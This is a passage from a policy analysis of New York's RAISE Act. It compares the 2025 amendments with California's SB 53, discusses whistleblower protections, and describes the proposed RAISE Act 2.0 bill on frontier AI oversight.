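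Dayen had feared something like this, suggesting that the redline might make federal preemption "obsolete" by giving the industry what it wanted in the states. The congressional draft was tougher than that fear implied. Roll Call reports that it allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day and required large developers to hire licensed outside organizations to check them twice a year. SB 53 requires no such checks, so the draft went further than the terms the states had in common.

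Safety groups want federal law to set a minimum standard. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Encode AI asked Congress to set binding safety standards while letting states go further (ARI, 2026). As of early December, none of the three main federal proposals on frontier AI would have overridden stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, and none had passed.

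A "patchwork" of state laws is also less of a practical problem than it sounds. New York's deadline is shorter than California's, but a company can meet both by reporting within 72 hours. It can also carry out the audits Illinois requires without breaking either state's law. Such differences add cost, but a company can still obey every state at once. The case for matching laws is strongest for definitions, such as which models and incidents the law covers.

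### Whether SB 53 is a floor

Bores claimed that the final deal "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". The deal does show that a state can start from California's text and add to it. Illinois then went further with SB 315, which IAPP's *A view from DC* describes as a response to the California and New York laws, distinguished mainly by independent audits.

It is harder to show that New York's changes caused any of this. Illinois could have added audits even if New York had copied SB 53 word for word. Early versions of SB 53 had already included third-party audits, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

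The December negotiations also provide evidence against Bores's position. New York went beyond SB 53 on deadlines, detail, repeat penalties and administration. But the governor would accept nothing stricter than California's terms on which companies face the heavier duties and whether a dangerous model may be released, so SB 53 did act as a ceiling on those two questions in New York in 2025.

Hochul has since moved toward the sponsors' position. In September 2026, before the act had taken effect, she said the state was exploring ways to strengthen it. Edwards called this "a significant about-face".

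### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 clearly protects employees better than New York's law does. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the California law protects certain AI whistleblowers, requires some companies to set up anonymous reporting channels, and bans confidentiality agreements that would stop employees from speaking out. CSIS found such protections in most of the frontier AI frameworks it compared; the RAISE Act was one of two exceptions.

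The RAISE Act lost its whistleblower protections before the amendments. An early draft protected employees who reported a "substantial risk of critical harm", as Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described that May, but the sponsors dropped the protection before the June vote. The amendments could have restored it, since New York was copying so much else from California's SB 53, but California's protections are in its labor code, apart from the sections that New York used.

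Section 740 of New York's Labor Law gives employees some protection. It bars retaliation against workers who report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If an engineer in Manhattan tells the attorney general in 2027 that her employer skipped a test its framework required, section 740 should protect her, because breaking the framework violates the RAISE Act. She would usually have to raise the problem with her employer first.

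Section 740 protects a broader group of workers than SB 53. It covers employees of all kinds, former employees and many contractors, while SB 53's main protection covers staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. But section 740 does not require a company to create an anonymous reporting channel. It also may not protect an engineer in San Francisco who reports to New York, and many frontier developers have most of their staff in California.

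Attorney General Letitia James has tried to make reporting easier without a new law. On 17 September 2026, *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026) covered her appeal to AI workers. The appeal directed them to her office's secure portal, which accepts anonymous complaints, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). If five people knew about a skipped test, their employer may still guess who filed an anonymous complaint, and the portal itself gives that person no right to sue.

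### RAISE Act 2.0

Gounardes said in January 2026 that he was "happy where we ended" but expected to return to the subject. He did so on 15 May, seven weeks after Hochul signed the amendments. His bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), would require the new office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by 1 July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". This would restore much of the June text's requirement for reasonable protections. It would also address the complaint that the original standard was vague, because the office would have to spell out the standards after consulting developers, academics and others, and review them every year.

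Another Senate bill introduced that day, *S 10373* (FastDemocracy, 2026), dealt with third-party checks on whether developers comply with the law. Both bills went to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee.

In late October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much larger bill, S10731, which they call the RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop and BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* describe its main provisions. Some of these provisions revive parts of the June text in a new form, while others go beyond it.

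| Proposal | Closest earlier provision | Restored or new |
|---|---|---|
| Cover frontier developers that have spent over $1 billion on development in three years | June text's test of $100 million in computing costs | Restored idea, higher threshold |
| Let the attorney general seek court orders to stop dangerous activities, including deployment in New York | June text's injunctions and release ban | Largely restored |
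| Report significant increases in risk within 72 hours | June text's reports of events that had not yet hurt anyone | Partly restored |
| Independent examiners, licensed by the state | Yearly audit in a draft before June 2025 | New compared with the June text |
| Risk assessments every 90 days | Summaries of "any" assessments in the amended text | New |
| Quarterly reports on automated AI research and computing | None | New |
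| State power to limit computing for training and automated research | None | New |
| Penalties of up to $1 million a day, then $3 million a day | Fixed maximums in both texts | New |

The spending test addresses the revenue gap because it could cover a laboratory that had never sold anything. The federal FRONTIER Act, a later bill from Trahan, contains a similar figure. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that bill, reports that one of the bill's higher tiers has a threshold of $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months combined with $50 million in revenue. The commentary calls the gap left by revenue-only tests the "Ilya loophole".

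After ten days, the daily penalties could total $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, equal to the June text's maximums, which the amendments removed. After 30 days, they could total $30 million and $90 million.

The amended text sets no minimum number of risk assessments, and the 90-day rule would add one. The examiners would check what companies tell regulators. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which supports the bill, told StateScoop that much of what regulators know comes from companies' voluntary disclosures or from employees who speak up and sometimes lose their careers for it. He said that outside experts with the same technical background as company researchers could evaluate the companies' claims critically.

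The bill is imperfect evidence of what the sponsors thought the law had lost through the amendments. They introduced it after the Hugging Face breach, and StateScoop reports that they cited recent incidents as a reason for it. The limits on computing and the reports on automated research have more to do with the pace of AI development in 2026 than with anything lost in December 2025. The May bill came before the breach, so it is a clearer sign that Gounardes regretted losing the reasonableness standard.

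The opposing case was already made in the debate over the June text. An American Enterprise Institute report published on 22 October, shortly before the bill appeared, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That objection applies most strongly to the power to limit computing, since officials would have to decide when a training run had become too dangerous to continue at full scale. The 90-day assessments and outside examiners are easier to reconcile with the report's support for transparency, because they would make companies' disclosures more reliable.

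On 2 November the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee, according to BKReader. Unpassed bills lapse when the Legislature's two-year term ends on 31 December 2026, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January. It would then have to pass both houses and be signed by the governor, who could again ask for chapter amendments.
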